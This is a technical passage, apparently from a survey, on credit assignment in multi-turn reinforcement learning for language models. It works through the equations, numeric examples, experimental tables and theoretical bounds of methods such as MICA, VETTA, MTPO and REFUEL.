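Newer methods combine several estimates, hoping that their errors partly offset each other. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MICA*, train models for emotional support, where a judge can rate the user's state after every turn. The state consists of three numbers for unmet needs, such as the need to feel understood, and the user's distance from zero measures how much support is still missing. The reward $r_t$ at turn $t$ is the decrease in this distance, and the return $R_t$ is the discounted sum of the rewards from turn $t$ to the end. The advantage mixes the two:

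$$A_t = \alpha\, \frac{R_t - \mu_t}{\sigma_t} + (1 - \alpha)\, \frac{r_t - \mu}{\sigma}$$

The learner holds four conversations from the same starting point. Across these conversations, $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the mean and standard deviation of the returns at turn $t$, while $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the immediate rewards at all turns. Zhang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5.

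The two parts have different biases. The immediate reward leaves out a reply's later effects. The return includes them, but using it means comparing replies that follow different histories. Without discounting, $R_t$ equals the user's distance just before the reply minus the distance at the end. Suppose two conversations both end at distance 2, but before turn 5 one user is at distance 10 and the other at 4. The returns are 8 and 2, so the fifth reply in the first conversation gets far more credit, even though that user was probably further away because the earlier replies were worse. Averaging the return with the immediate reward weakens this effect but doesn't remove it. It also reduces variance, by half if the two parts are uncorrelated.

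MICA needs no critic and no extra conversations, but the judge has to rate every turn. The table gives scores on EMPA, the emotional-support benchmark that the training reward is modeled on. The fourth column shows scores for a related algorithm that uses only the immediate rewards.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | Immediate rewards only | MICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.7 | 28.2 | 50.3 | 58.2 |
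| Qwen3-8B | 13.3 | 33.7 | 36.9 | 41.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 53.5 | 56.8 | 62.8 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 68.9 | 73.6 | 78.3 | 84.2 |

GRPO used the same ratings but summed them into one score per conversation. Between two fifths and three quarters of MICA's gain over GRPO therefore seems to come from keeping the ratings separate by turn, and the rest from the mixture. Replacing the judge during training changed the EMPA scores by at most 2.7 points. But few kinds of conversation offer a meaningful rating after every turn, which Zhang and colleagues name as a key limitation.

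Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VETTA*, combine credit for complete replies with credit for the tokens inside them. A critic predicts the reward both before each reply and before each token. For the replies, the advantage follows from the changes in its predictions:

$$\delta_k = r_k + \gamma V(s_{k+1}) - V(s_k), \qquad A_k = \delta_k + \gamma\lambda A_{k+1}$$

The setting $\lambda$ trades bias against variance. At $\lambda = 0$ the credit for a reply depends entirely on the critic's next prediction, and at $\lambda = 1$ it depends on the rewards that actually followed. VETTA uses 0.95 for replies and 1 for tokens. It then adds the two, after subtracting the average token advantage in each reply:

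$$A_{k,j} = A_k^{\text{turn}} + \alpha\big(A_{k,j}^{\text{token}} - \bar{A}_k^{\text{token}}\big)$$

The subtraction limits tokens to redistributing credit within a reply. In one set of runs on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, the agent succeeded 72.8 percent of the time with the subtraction and 55.0 percent without it. It succeeded 59.8 percent of the time with credit for replies alone and 67.4 percent with credit for tokens alone, although the token-only version had a slightly higher average score for how well purchases matched the request.

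The critic keeps only the first two of the pretrained model's 28 layers, which cut the time spent on the critic by about 87 to 91 percent and raised success rates. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, VETTA reached 91.9 percent on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text, compared with 72.8 percent for GRPO. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it reached 95.5 percent, only slightly above the 94.3 percent reached with a critic that judged only complete replies. The reported margins of error come from repeated tests of the same trained model rather than from repeated training, so small differences may not be reliable. VETTA's tasks also have clear rules for success and no human user, so its results are weaker evidence about open conversation than those of CollabLLM or MICA.

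### Comparing whole conversations

All these methods need a numerical reward, but Lang and colleagues train on comparisons instead. In their method, multi-turn preference optimization (MTPO), the learner holds two conversations from the same starting point and is trained on which one is judged better. This avoids the Bradley-Terry model's assumption that each conversation has a fixed score. Fixed scores cannot represent raters who on average prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

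With such preferences, there may be no conversation that beats all others. MTPO therefore looks for a Nash equilibrium, here a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. As in RLHF, a KL penalty keeps the learner close to the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the model from which training starts. The value of a reply then depends on the policy $\pi$ that continues the conversation and on an opponent $\pi'$:

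$$Q_\alpha^{\pi, \pi'}(s_h, y_h) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[P(s_{H+1} \succ \pi') - \alpha \sum_{h'=h}^{H} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)[s_{h'}] \;\middle|\; s_h, y_h\right]$$

$P(s_{H+1} \succ \pi')$ is the probability that a rater prefers the finished conversation to one held by $\pi'$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The opponent starts from the beginning of the conversation, not from $s_h$. Even the best reply after a poor start can therefore have a low value, because the opponent may have avoided that start.

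In the meeting example, suppose the opponent is the learner itself, which asks half the time, and raters always prefer success to failure but have no preference between two successes or two failures. A successful conversation then wins with probability 0.64 and a failed one with probability 0.14. Without the penalty, the question has a value of 0.56 and the guess 0.44. The question still has the higher value, but the gap is half the gap in Q-values.

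At each step $t$, MTPO plays the current policy against itself and updates it at every history by

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid s)^{\alpha\eta_t}\; \pi_t(y \mid s)^{1 - \alpha\eta_t}\; e^{\eta_t Q_\alpha^{\pi_t, \pi_t}(s,\, y)}$$

where $\eta_t$ is the size of the step. The update raises the probability of replies that lead to winning conversations and pulls the policy back towards the reference. With $\eta_t = 2$ and no penalty, a single update raises the probability of asking from 50 to 56 percent.

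Lang and colleagues prove that the policy converges to the equilibrium $\pi^\star$. For step sizes $\eta_t = 2/(\alpha(t+2))$,

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^\star \,\|\, \pi_t\big) \leq \frac{32\,H\,B^2}{\alpha^2 (t+1)}, \qquad B \leq \max\left\{4\alpha H \ln\frac{1}{p_{\min}},\; 1\right\}$$

Here the divergence is over whole conversations, $B$ limits the size of the Q-values, and $p_{\min}$ is the smallest nonzero probability that the reference policy gives to any reply. The result holds for the latest policy, not just for an average of all the policies so far. But it assumes exact Q-values and a separate update for every history, and $p_{\min}$ is tiny for language models. A reply of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 1 in 150, has a probability of about $e^{-501}$. For ten turns, the bound would fall to 1 only after more than 100 billion steps, so although the theorem shows that the method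 has the right objective, it doesn't show that training achieves it in practice.

The working version estimates values with a critic instead of computing them exactly, and the critic makes one prediction per turn. It also uses a preference model trained beforehand in place of people. Lang and colleagues tested it on Education Dialogue, in which a teacher explains a topic to a student. The student may prefer discussion to lectures, for example, and the teacher doesn't know this at the start. Google's Gemini Ultra generated the original conversations and judged which of two conversations was better. Smaller T5 models then learned to play the teacher and the student.

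The experiment's two single-turn baselines both compare two replies to the same history. In the "reward" baseline, the judge reads the replies and predicts which would lead to a better conversation. In the "value" baseline, both conversations continue to the end and the judge compares the results. Lang and colleagues trained each baseline with ordinary RLHF and with Nash-MD, a single-turn method that also seeks an equilibrium. They also included a multi-turn version of RLHF and MTPO-τ, a variant that generates its conversations with a blend of the current and reference policies. The table gives the percentage of comparisons won, with a smaller model, Flan-T5 XL, as the judge.

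| Opponent | Opponent's wins against the starting model | Multi-turn RLHF's wins against it | MTPO's wins against it | MTPO-τ's wins against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 78.8 | 90.9 | 90.7 |
| Single-turn reward, RLHF | 83.6 | 60.1 | 60.8 | 64.6 |
| Single-turn reward, Nash-MD | 65.3 | 67.2 | 71.9 | 75.8 |
| Single-turn value, RLHF | 80.3 | 59.2 | 60.4 | 63.4 |
| Single-turn value, Nash-MD | 67.6 | 55.0 | 70.2 | 73.0 |
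| Multi-turn RLHF | 78.8 | – | 56.7 | 58.8 |
| MTPO | 90.9 | 43.3 | – | 56.1 |

All three multi-turn methods beat every single-turn baseline in direct comparison. But multi-turn RLHF beat the starting model less often than single-turn RLHF did, so a model's record against one opponent does not reliably predict its record against another.

The most informative result for credit assignment is that the value baseline did no better than the reward baseline. With RLHF, the value baseline won only 48.5 percent of direct comparisons between the two, even though its labels were based on how conversations ended and the reward baseline's were based on a guess about how they would go. Lang and colleagues suggest that outcome labels become outdated as the learner changes, because they describe how conversations went under an earlier policy. They also suggest that comparing replies to the same history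 does not show how whole conversations compare. The multi-turn methods used both fresh conversations and judgements of whole conversations, so the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

With Gemini Ultra as the judge and 770-million-parameter models, MTPO-τ beat the single-turn reward baseline 72.3 percent of the time, while multi-turn RLHF beat it 54.8 percent of the time. With 3-billion-parameter models, multi-turn RLHF won 82 percent of the time and MTPO-τ between 93 and 95 percent (the paper's two figures for this pairing don't add up to 100). A second task had a numerical reward, the price a car dealer gets in a simulated sale. MTPO, learning from preferences, averaged 58.6, compared with 53.2 for multi-turn RLHF and 58.4 for reinforcement learning on the true price.

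T5 is far weaker than current models, and the students and customers were also small models, so the ranking of the methods may not hold for stronger models. No human judged the conversations. Still, the value baseline's poor result is a reason to collect new outcome labels during training, as REFUEL does by running pairs of rollouts from histories the current learner produced.

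## REFUEL: regression on the difference in future reward

ArCHer and MTPO use a second network, a critic, to train every reply on the final reward, after histories that the learner produced itself. REFUEL (Gao et al., ICLR 2025) does this without a critic. The learner continues a conversation in two ways from the same point. Training then adjusts the probabilities of the two replies at that point to match the difference between the final rewards, called the relative future reward.

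### The algorithm

REFUEL needs a chat model to start from, a reward model that scores complete conversations, and a user or user simulator. In round $t$, the current learner $\pi_t$ collects data in five steps:

1. Draw a turn $h$ at random from 1 to $H$.
2. Let $\pi_t$ talk with the user until it is due to give its reply at turn $h$. This produces the history $s_h$.
3. Sample two replies to this history from $\pi_t$, independently of each other. Call them $y_h$ and $y_h'$.
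4. Continue the conversation from each reply to the end, with $\pi_t$ as the assistant. The complete transcripts are $s_{H+1}$ and $s_{H+1}'$.
5. Score both transcripts with the reward model.

After collecting many such pairs, the developer trains a copy of the learner, $\pi$, to minimize the average of

$$\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left(\ln\frac{\pi(y_h \mid s_h)}{\pi_t(y_h \mid s_h)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y_h' \mid s_h)}{\pi_t(y_h' \mid s_h)}\right) - \big(r(s_{H+1}) - r(s_{H+1}')\big)\right)^2$$

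The result is $\pi_{t+1}$, which collects the data for the next round. Since $\pi_t$ stays fixed during training, its log-probabilities need computing only once.

At the start of a round, $\pi$ equals $\pi_t$ and both log ratios are zero. Training then makes the reply with the higher final reward more likely relative to the other, until the gap between the log ratios is $\eta$ times the difference in reward. DPO also compares two log ratios, but it uses only which reply is better. REFUEL also uses the size of the difference in reward, so a small difference requires only a small change in the policy.

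Only the two replies at turn $h$ enter the loss. The history is input, and the later replies matter only through the final reward. The learner still trains on every turn, because $h$ varies across examples. The history, the replies and the rollouts are all on-policy when they are collected.

In their main experiment, Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-it for two rounds, with about 64,000 pairs per round. The opening prompts came from UltraInteract, a dataset of reasoning tasks, and Llama-3.1-70B-it played the user. For each prompt, they sampled a conversation length between 1 and 5 turns, and then a turn $h$ within it. The learner completed one whole conversation, then went back to turn $h$ and produced a second reply and ending from the same history. They trained in batches of 128 pairs, or about 500 updates per pass through the data. Each round took two hours of training on eight H100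 processors.

### From the objective to the loss

The loss follows from an objective much like the one in RLHF. At each history, the new policy should choose replies with high Q-values without moving too far from the old policy:

$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{h,\, s_h \sim d_h^{\pi_t}}\left[\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_h)}\big[Q_h^{\pi_t}(s_h, y)\big] - \frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_h)\,\|\,\pi_t(\cdot \mid s_h)\big)\right]$$

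The Q-value replaces the single-turn reward, the latest policy replaces the fixed reference policy, and $1/\eta$ replaces $\beta$. A larger $\eta$ therefore lets the new policy move further from the latest one. In the paper's formula, the replies in the first term come from $\pi_t$ instead of $\pi$. This must be a mistake, because the term would then be the same for every $\pi$, and the best choice would be to leave the policy unchanged.

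To find the solution, define

$$\pi^{\text{new}}(y \mid s_h) = \frac{\pi_t(y \mid s_h)\, e^{\eta Q_h^{\pi_t}(s_h, y)}}{Z(s_h)}, \qquad Z(s_h) = \sum_y \pi_t(y \mid s_h)\, e^{\eta Q_h^{\pi_t}(s_h, y)}$$

With this definition, the expression in large brackets equals

$$\frac{1}{\eta}\Big(\ln Z(s_h) - \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_h)\,\|\,\pi^{\text{new}}(\cdot \mid s_h)\big)\Big)$$

The term $\ln Z(s_h)$ does not depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is smallest, at zero, when $\pi = \pi^{\text{new}}$. So if the network can represent $\pi^{\text{new}}$, it is the next policy $\pi_{t+1}$. Taking logarithms and rearranging expresses the Q-value through the two policies:

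$$Q_h^{\pi_t}(s_h, y) = \frac{1}{\eta}\left(\ln Z(s_h) + \ln\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y \mid s_h)}{\pi_t(y \mid s_h)}\right)$$

As in DPO, the normalizing term $Z(s_h)$ cancels when one subtracts the equation for $y_h'$ from the equation for $y_h$. With $Q(y)$ short for the Q-value of reply $y$ at this history, and $\rho(y)$ for its new probability divided by its old one, this leaves

$$Q(y_h) - Q(y_h') = \frac{\ln\rho(y_h) - \ln\rho(y_h')}{\eta}$$

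REFUEL fits the right-hand side to the left by least squares, using observed final rewards in place of the unknown Q-values. The learner's log-probabilities therefore serve as the critic.

### One update in numbers

In the example of the two meetings with Sam, guessing has a Q-value of 0.60 and asking has a Q-value of 0.85. Suppose the learner now guesses 60 percent of the time and asks 40 percent of the time. With $\eta = 2$, the exact update is:

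| | Guess | Ask |
|---|---|---|
| Old probability | 0.600 | 0.400 |
| Q-value | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| $e^{\eta Q}$ | 3.320 | 5.474 |
| Old probability times $e^{\eta Q}$ | 1.992 | 2.190 |
| New probability (divided by the sum, 4.182) | 0.476 | 0.524 |
| Log of new probability over old | −0.231 | 0.269 |

The two log ratios differ by 0.269 + 0.231 = 0.50. Dividing by $\eta$ gives 0.25, which is the difference between the Q-values.

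The update raises the assistant's success rate from 70.0 to 73.1 percent. If the Q-values stay the same, each further round multiplies the odds of asking by $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65, and after ten rounds the assistant asks 99 percent of the time. With $\eta = 10$, a single round would raise the probability of asking to 89 percent.

Gao and colleagues used $\eta = 100$ in the first round of their main experiment and $\eta = 10$ in the second. These values mean little without the scale of the reward, because $\eta$ multiplies it. The experiment used the reward model's raw scores, and if those were ten times smaller, $\eta$ would have to be ten times larger to produce the same update.

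### An unbiased but noisy target

A rollout gives one sample of the final reward, whereas the Q-value is the average over all the ways the conversation could continue. The substitution works because both rollouts use $\pi_t$, so the expected difference between their rewards is exactly the difference between the Q-values. If $D$ is the observed difference, $\Delta Q$ the true one and $f$ the policy's fitted value, the expected loss for a given pair of replies is

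$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f - D)^2\big] = (f - \Delta Q)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(D)$$

The variance doesn't depend on $f$, so with enough data the best fit is still $f = \Delta Q$.

When a question is paired with a guess and final rewards are 0 or 1, $D$ is 1 in 34 percent of cases, 0 in 57 percent and −1 in 9 percent. The average is 0.34 − 0.09 = 0.25, which is the true difference, but no single pair gives that value. The standard deviation is 0.61, more than twice the true difference. If the network fitted one pair exactly, the probability of asking would rise from 40 to 83 percent if $D$ were 1, or fall to 8 percent if $D$ were −1.

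REFUEL therefore depends on averaging. As with the earlier estimates, it takes about 24 comparisons between a question and a guess before the measured difference is twice its standard error. Since the learner samples both replies itself, only 48 percent of pairs contain one question and one guess, so it needs about 50 pairs. In practice the same history hardly ever occurs twice, so the network has to average over similar histories. How well it does this has to be tested experimentally.

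Sharing a history does remove one source of noise. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *RTPO*, a later method for agents that use software tools, split the final reward $R$ of a conversation into three parts, here with $V$ for the average Q-value at a history:

$$R - \mathbb{E}[R] = \underbrace{R - Q(s_h, y_h)}_{\text{luck after the reply}} + \underbrace{Q(s_h, y_h) - V(s_h)}_{\text{merit of the reply}} + \underbrace{V(s_h) - \mathbb{E}[R]}_{\text{effect of the history}}$$

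GRPO applied to whole conversations mixes the effect of the history, the merit of the replies, and luck. If two rollouts share a history, its effect cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other, leaving the merit of the replies and luck. Errors in the reward model partly cancel too. If it overrates every conversation about printers by the same amount, the difference in reward is unaffected, but a bias toward long transcripts still distorts the difference whenever one reply leads to a longer conversation.

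### What REFUEL adds to REBEL

REFUEL extends REBEL, a single-turn method that Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *REBEL*. REBEL's loss has the same form, with a prompt $x$ in place of the history and the reward of each reply in place of the final reward:

$$\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left(\ln\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y' \mid x)}{\pi_t(y' \mid x)}\right) - \big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big)\right)^2$$

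One reply comes from the current learner and the other from a base distribution $\mu$, which can be a fixed dataset or the learner itself. If both replies come from the learner and the conversation has a single turn, REFUEL and REBEL are the same algorithm. REFUEL adds the random turn, the self-generated history and the two rollouts to REBEL.

REBEL's own results support using the size of the reward difference. In summarizing Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred the summaries of a 2.8-billion-parameter REBEL model to human-written ones 70.2 percent of the time. The figure was 67.4 percent for PPO and 63.1 percent for a version of DPO with fresh replies, which, unlike REBEL, used only which reply had the higher reward. With 6.9 billion parameters, REBEL and PPO were nearly level, at 78.1 and 77.6 percent, but PPO also has to keep a critic in memory.

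REBEL's derivation extends to whole conversations, with everything the assistant says treated as one long reply, only if each reply fully determines what comes next. This isn't true when a user is involved. The closed-form solution would multiply the probability of every conversation by $e^{\eta r}$, which changes the users' behavior as well as the assistant's. In the meeting example with $\eta = 2$, users would have to answer the question clearly about 94 percent of the time instead of 90, and no update to the assistant can bring that about. REFUEL uses Q-values, which average over the users' answers, so its solution changes only the assistant's replies.

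The users' randomness also rules out a method that worked for REBEL. In one experiment, Gao and colleagues sampled five replies per prompt and trained on the best and the worst, which increased the difference in reward. This works for REBEL because a reply's score doesn't depend on later events. Choosing REFUEL's pairs by their final rewards would favour lucky rollouts. Five conversations that all continue from the same guess include at least one success and one failure 91 percent of the time. The best and worst would then differ by a full point even though the replies have the same value, so the target would be biased.

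Other developers use a related loss with one reply at a time. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analyses the losses behind the Kimi models, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. One version replaces the second reply with the average reward of several replies. This introduces a small bias, because the correct normalizing term is $\frac{1}{\eta}\ln Z$, not the average. In the meeting example, the average is 0.70 and the correct value is about 0.715. Fitting both log ratios to the average would require probabilities of 0.491 and 0.540, which add up to more than one. Using the difference between two replies avoids this problem but makes the target noisier.

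### What the theory guarantees

In Theorem 1, Gao and colleagues prove that REFUEL can come close to the performance of any comparison policy $\pi^*$ that its training data cover, given assumptions about the quality of the regression fit and the starting policy.

Let $f_t(s, y, y')$ be the scaled difference in log ratios between $\pi_{t+1}$ and $\pi_t$. The assumption about the fit is that in every round

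$$\mathbb{E}_{h,\; s \sim d_h^{\pi_t},\; y, y' \sim \pi_t}\Big[\big(f_t(s,y,y') - (Q_h^{\pi_t}(s,y) - Q_h^{\pi_t}(s,y'))\big)^2\Big] \leq \epsilon$$

The fit has to be good on average over the learner's own histories and replies, not for every possible one. The coverage assumption is that two coefficients are finite, one for histories and one for replies:

$$C_s = \max_{h,\,s,\,t}\; \frac{d_h^{\pi^*}(s)}{d_h^{\pi_t}(s)}, \qquad C_y = \max_{h,\,s,\,y,\,t}\; \frac{\pi^*(y \mid s)}{\pi_t(y \mid s)}$$

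Finally, training starts from a policy that gives every possible reply the same probability. For a suitable $\eta$, at least one of the policies from $T$ rounds then satisfies

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_t) \leq O\left(H\sqrt{\frac{1}{T}} + H\sqrt{C_s\, C_y\, \epsilon}\right)$$

The first term of the bound shrinks with more rounds, and the second shrinks as the regression fits better. The theorem does not identify the policy that satisfies the bound, so a developer would have to find it by testing.

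The assumption of a uniformly random start is false, since nobody begins with a model that writes random text. It also makes the bound very weak. The paper's proof gives the first term as $2CH\sqrt{\ln Y / T}$, where $Y$ is the number of possible replies and $C$ limits the size of the fitted advantages. For replies of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, $\ln Y$ is about 1,150. With five turns ($H = 5$) and $C = 1$, reducing the term to 0.1 takes about 11.5 million rounds, whereas the main experiment used two rounds.

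This assumption is easy to drop, because the proof uses it only to bound the divergence of $\pi^*$ from the starting policy. If training starts from a chat model, that divergence can replace $\ln Y$. A divergence of 20 would reduce the number of rounds to 200,000, which is still far more than are used in practice.

Coverage is a more serious difficulty. Suppose the comparison policy always asks about the meeting, while the learner at first asks 40 percent of the time. $C_y$ is then 1/0.4 = 2.5. If each of five turns contains a choice like this, the comparison policy is $2.5^4$, or about 39, times as likely as the learner to produce its own history up to the fifth turn, and $C_s C_y$ is about 98. To keep the second term below 0.1, the learner would have to fit differences in Q-values to within about 0.003 on average. The ratios are far larger for real text. If the comparison policy is twice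 as likely as the learner to produce each token of a 100-token reply, the ratio for that reply is about $10^{30}$.

The history coefficient $C_s$ measures a shift that self-generated conversations don't remove. REFUEL trains on histories that the current learner produces, so they match those it would currently meet in use. But the performance difference lemma, applied to a better policy $\pi^*$, averages the learner's shortfall over the histories that $\pi^*$ would reach. The learner may seldom reach those histories, and its fit there may be poor. As the learner improves, its histories may come closer to those of $\pi^*$, but the theorem assumes adequate coverage in every round and doesn't prove that coverage improves. Gao and colleagues note that such methods do not explore strategically. For example, if a model asks a question in one of every 1,000 replies, only about 2 of every 1,000 pairs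 of replies will include one.

The regression error $\epsilon$ is also hard to check, because it measures distance from true Q-values, which nobody observes. The training loss can't replace it, because randomness in the rollouts adds to the loss even when the fit is perfect. In the meeting example, this randomness alone leaves a loss of about 0.37 on pairs of a question and a guess.

Huang and colleagues give a stronger analysis for single-turn training, including an on-policy version of REBEL. They measure the starting model's coverage by $C_{\text{base}}$, the average number of attempts it needs to produce a best possible reply. If every update were exact, the model's reward after $t$ rounds would fall short of the best possible by at most $\ln C_{\text{base}}/(\eta t)$. For example, a model that needs 100 attempts would be within 0.12 of the best possible reward after 20 rounds with $\eta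 = 2$. This bound is far more useful than one based on $\ln Y$.

Their analysis also gives a reason to replace the reference policy after every round, as REBEL and REFUEL do. They construct a case in which ordinary policy-gradient training steadily raises the average reward but makes the best reply exponentially rare by moving probability to replies that are merely good. They call this coverage collapse. A KL penalty towards the original model doesn't prevent it, because the penalty has to be weak for the learner to improve much. With a new reference each round, the penalty can be strong, and the small improvements from each round still add up.

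But real updates are approximate, and the guarantee for them requires a very small error. With 20 rounds, $\eta = 2$ and $C_{\text{base}} = 100$, the average squared error must be below about 4 in ten million. Huang and colleagues prove that on-policy REBEL can meet their requirement with a manageable amount of data if the policy and the reward are both simple functions of the same fixed features. Language models may not satisfy this condition, and the analysis does not include a user whose answers depend on earlier replies.

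### Why differences are easier to fit

Gao and colleagues also argue that $\epsilon$ can be small under a weaker condition than older theory required. They compare REFUEL with natural policy gradient, an algorithm Sham Kakade published in 2001. When it adjusts a policy's parameters, it limits how much the reply probabilities change rather than how much the parameters change.

The comparison uses log-linear policies, in which $\pi(y \mid s)$ is proportional to $\exp(\theta^\top \phi(s,y))$. Here $\phi(s,y)$ is a fixed list of numerical features of the history and reply, and training changes only the weights $\theta$. A standard analysis of natural policy gradient assumes that some weights $w$ make

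$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Q(s,y) - w^\top\phi(s,y))^2\big]$$

small. For REFUEL it is enough that some $w$ and some function $g$ make

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Q(s,y) - w^\top\phi(s,y) - g(s))^2\big]$$

small. The function $g$ can be as complicated as necessary, and the learner never has to learn it, because $g(s)$ is the same for both replies and disappears from their difference.

The paper's example has one prompt and two replies, both with a reward of 1. Their features are $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$, so any weights give the two replies opposite values. The best prediction for both is 0, which leaves a squared error of 1. REFUEL only has to predict the difference between the two rewards, which is 0, and setting all the weights to zero does this perfectly.

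In dialogue, the history often affects the outcome more than the next reply does. Suppose a user asks for help with a broken printer. If the problem is a loose cable, a good reply might have a Q-value of 0.90 and a poor one 0.80. If the circuit board has burnt out, the values might be 0.15 and 0.05. A critic has to learn that the second conversation will probably fail, while REFUEL needs to learn only that the good reply is better by 0.10 in both.

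Advantage methods also remove much of this variation by subtracting the average Q-value at each history. Gao and colleagues show that their condition is still weaker, because $g$ can be any function, while using the advantage fixes $g$ to one particular function.

"Weaker" here refers to which functions a policy can represent. It doesn't mean that REFUEL needs fewer conversations, and the variance of a difference between two independent rollouts is the sum of their variances. The proof of the comparison also covers only log-linear policies with fixed features, whereas a large network learns its own features and may predict absolute Q-values well. Even the weaker condition requires more than realizability in imitation learning, which requires only that the learner can represent the expert. For REFUEL, the network must be able to represent an approximate improvement on every policy it can represent.

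Working with differences also discards information, because a pair of terrible replies and a pair of excellent ones produce the same target if their rewards differ by the same amount. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* instead fits a policy to the absolute reward of each reply. It converts rewards to quantiles, which makes the normalizing term computable and removes the need for a second reply. Applying this to REFUEL would not be straightforward, because the method would need quantiles of Q-values and a rollout gives only one noisy sample of a Q-value.

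### Rollout cost and old histories

REFUEL plays each conversation to the end twice, but in short conversations most of the generated text goes into producing the history. With the conversation lengths Gao and colleagues used, one pair takes an average of five learner replies and three simulator messages after the opening prompt. Training only the last turn, on the learner's own histories, would take four replies and two messages, so the second ending adds a quarter to what the learner generates. In conversations of exactly 20 turns, it would add nearly half. DPO on stored pairs needs no new text.

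In a second experiment, with users' questions fixed in advance, REFUEL's win rate initially rose more slowly than that of REBEL trained on the last turn, but later overtook it. Gao and colleagues think REFUEL started more slowly because it spreads its early training over all turns.

More rollouts per reply would reduce the noise. With three from each reply, the standard deviation in the meeting example would fall from 0.61 to 0.35, but generating the rollouts would take three times as much computation. Using that computation on new histories might help more, since the regression already averages out noise across examples.

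Another way to use fewer rollouts is to reintroduce a second network. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) trains one to predict the final reward from the learner's own conversations, much as developers train an ordinary reward model. Standard single-turn methods such as PPO or GRPO then train the learner against these predictions. A ten-turn conversation provides ten examples for the predictor, without generating a second ending for any of them. But errors in the predictor misdirect the learner's training, as errors in a critic would, whereas REFUEL's random errors average out.

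The histories are on-policy only when the learner produces them. In the main experiment, all of the roughly 500 updates in a round used conversations generated by the policy from the start of that round. By the last update, the learner might have reached different histories, and the Q-values still reflected how the old policy would have continued.

The step size $\eta$ limits this drift, at least if the fit is exact. When Q-values lie between 0 and 1, one round can change a reply's probability by at most a factor of $e^{\eta}$. With $\eta = 0.1$, this factor is 1.11, so a history with four assistant replies becomes at most 1.5 times as likely. With $\eta = 2$, the same history could become almost 3,000 times as likely. Small steps keep the data relevant but require more rounds, each with new conversations.

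In their second experiment, Gao and colleagues collected new data after every 32 examples, so the histories were never far out of date. Training took two days on Anthropic's conversations and four days on UltraInteract, even though they trained only the last four layers of the network. Replacing the reference often also lets the policy move far from the original model, so on Anthropic's data they subtracted a penalty from the reward for replies that had become more likely than under the original model.

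The available evidence suggests that refreshing the histories once helps only slightly. REFUEL's average win rate rose by 0.3 percentage points in the second round of the main experiment. *DRIFT* (2026), which trains on reweighted conversations from a fixed policy, tested a similar refresh with a 3-billion-parameter model. Collecting new conversations after 100 of 200 training steps raised its average benchmark score from 60.5 to 61.2 percent. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the histories' age, because REFUEL's second round also added training and *DRIFT*'s refresh could supply successful corrections that the original model had never produced.

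Li and colleagues point out that histories can become outdated even in systems that collect data continuously. When many conversations run in parallel, the learner updates on the short ones, which finish first, while the long ones are still in progress under an older policy. Their method, RTPO, also compares several continuations from a shared history, but it trains the last turn first and works backwards. By the time it trains an early reply, the rollouts come from a policy that has already improved at the later turns. On tasks with software tools, RTPO outperformed other turn-level methods by 10.8 percent.

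Li and colleagues prove that this order leads to the best policy under assumptions that include a finite number of histories and fixed behaviour at the later turns. But a language model uses the same parameters at every turn, so training an early reply can change the later ones. REFUEL allows these changes and estimates the Q-values again in the next round, using new conversations generated by the changed policy.

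## Experiments that change who writes the training conversations

The main experiment in the REFUEL paper comes close to isolating the effect of who wrote the training histories. Gao and colleagues trained every version from Llama-3-8B-it with the same reward model. They had each version hold 500 five-turn conversations with Llama-3.1-70B-it as the user. GPT-4 compared these, turn by turn, with conversations by the original Llama-3-8B-it, so a win rate of 50 percent means training brought no improvement.

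### REFUEL and its baselines

The baselines combine four ways of collecting data with three training algorithms: DPO, REBEL and RLOO. RLOO is a simple policy-gradient method that compares each reply with the other replies sampled with it. The table shows who produces each part of a training example and the win rate averaged over the five turns.

| Training data | History | Replies | Continuation | RLOO | DPO | REBEL |
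|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last turn, stored pairs | Stored | Stored | None | 46.4 | 45.8 | 46.7 |
| Last turn, stored histories | Stored | Learner | None | 44.3 | 51.6 | 51.5 |
| Last turn, own histories | Learner | Learner | None | 48.0 | 53.7 | 54.2 |
| All turns, stored histories | Stored | Learner | Learner | 50.2 | 52.7 | 54.2 |
| All turns, own histories (REFUEL) | Learner | Learner | Learner | – | – | 56.6 |

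The REBEL column is the most informative because REFUEL uses the same loss. Using the learner's own histories instead of stored ones adds 2.7 points when it trains on the last turn and 2.5 when it trains on all turns. Training every turn on the final reward adds 2.7 points with stored histories and 2.4 with the learner's own. The two gains are about equal and almost independent, as expected if covariate shift and credit assignment are separate problems.

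Changing who wrote the replies made a larger difference. Training on stored pairs left all three models worse than the original. When the learner wrote both replies to stored histories, the win rate rose by 5.9 points for DPO and 4.8 for REBEL but fell by 2.1 for RLOO. Part of the rise may be due to conversation length, since 77 percent of the stored pairs came from single-turn conversations, compared with 54 percent of the examples with fresh replies. Newer methods still combine fresh replies with stored histories. *SAPD* (2026) does so for agents and does not claim to cover the histories that the student itself would produce.

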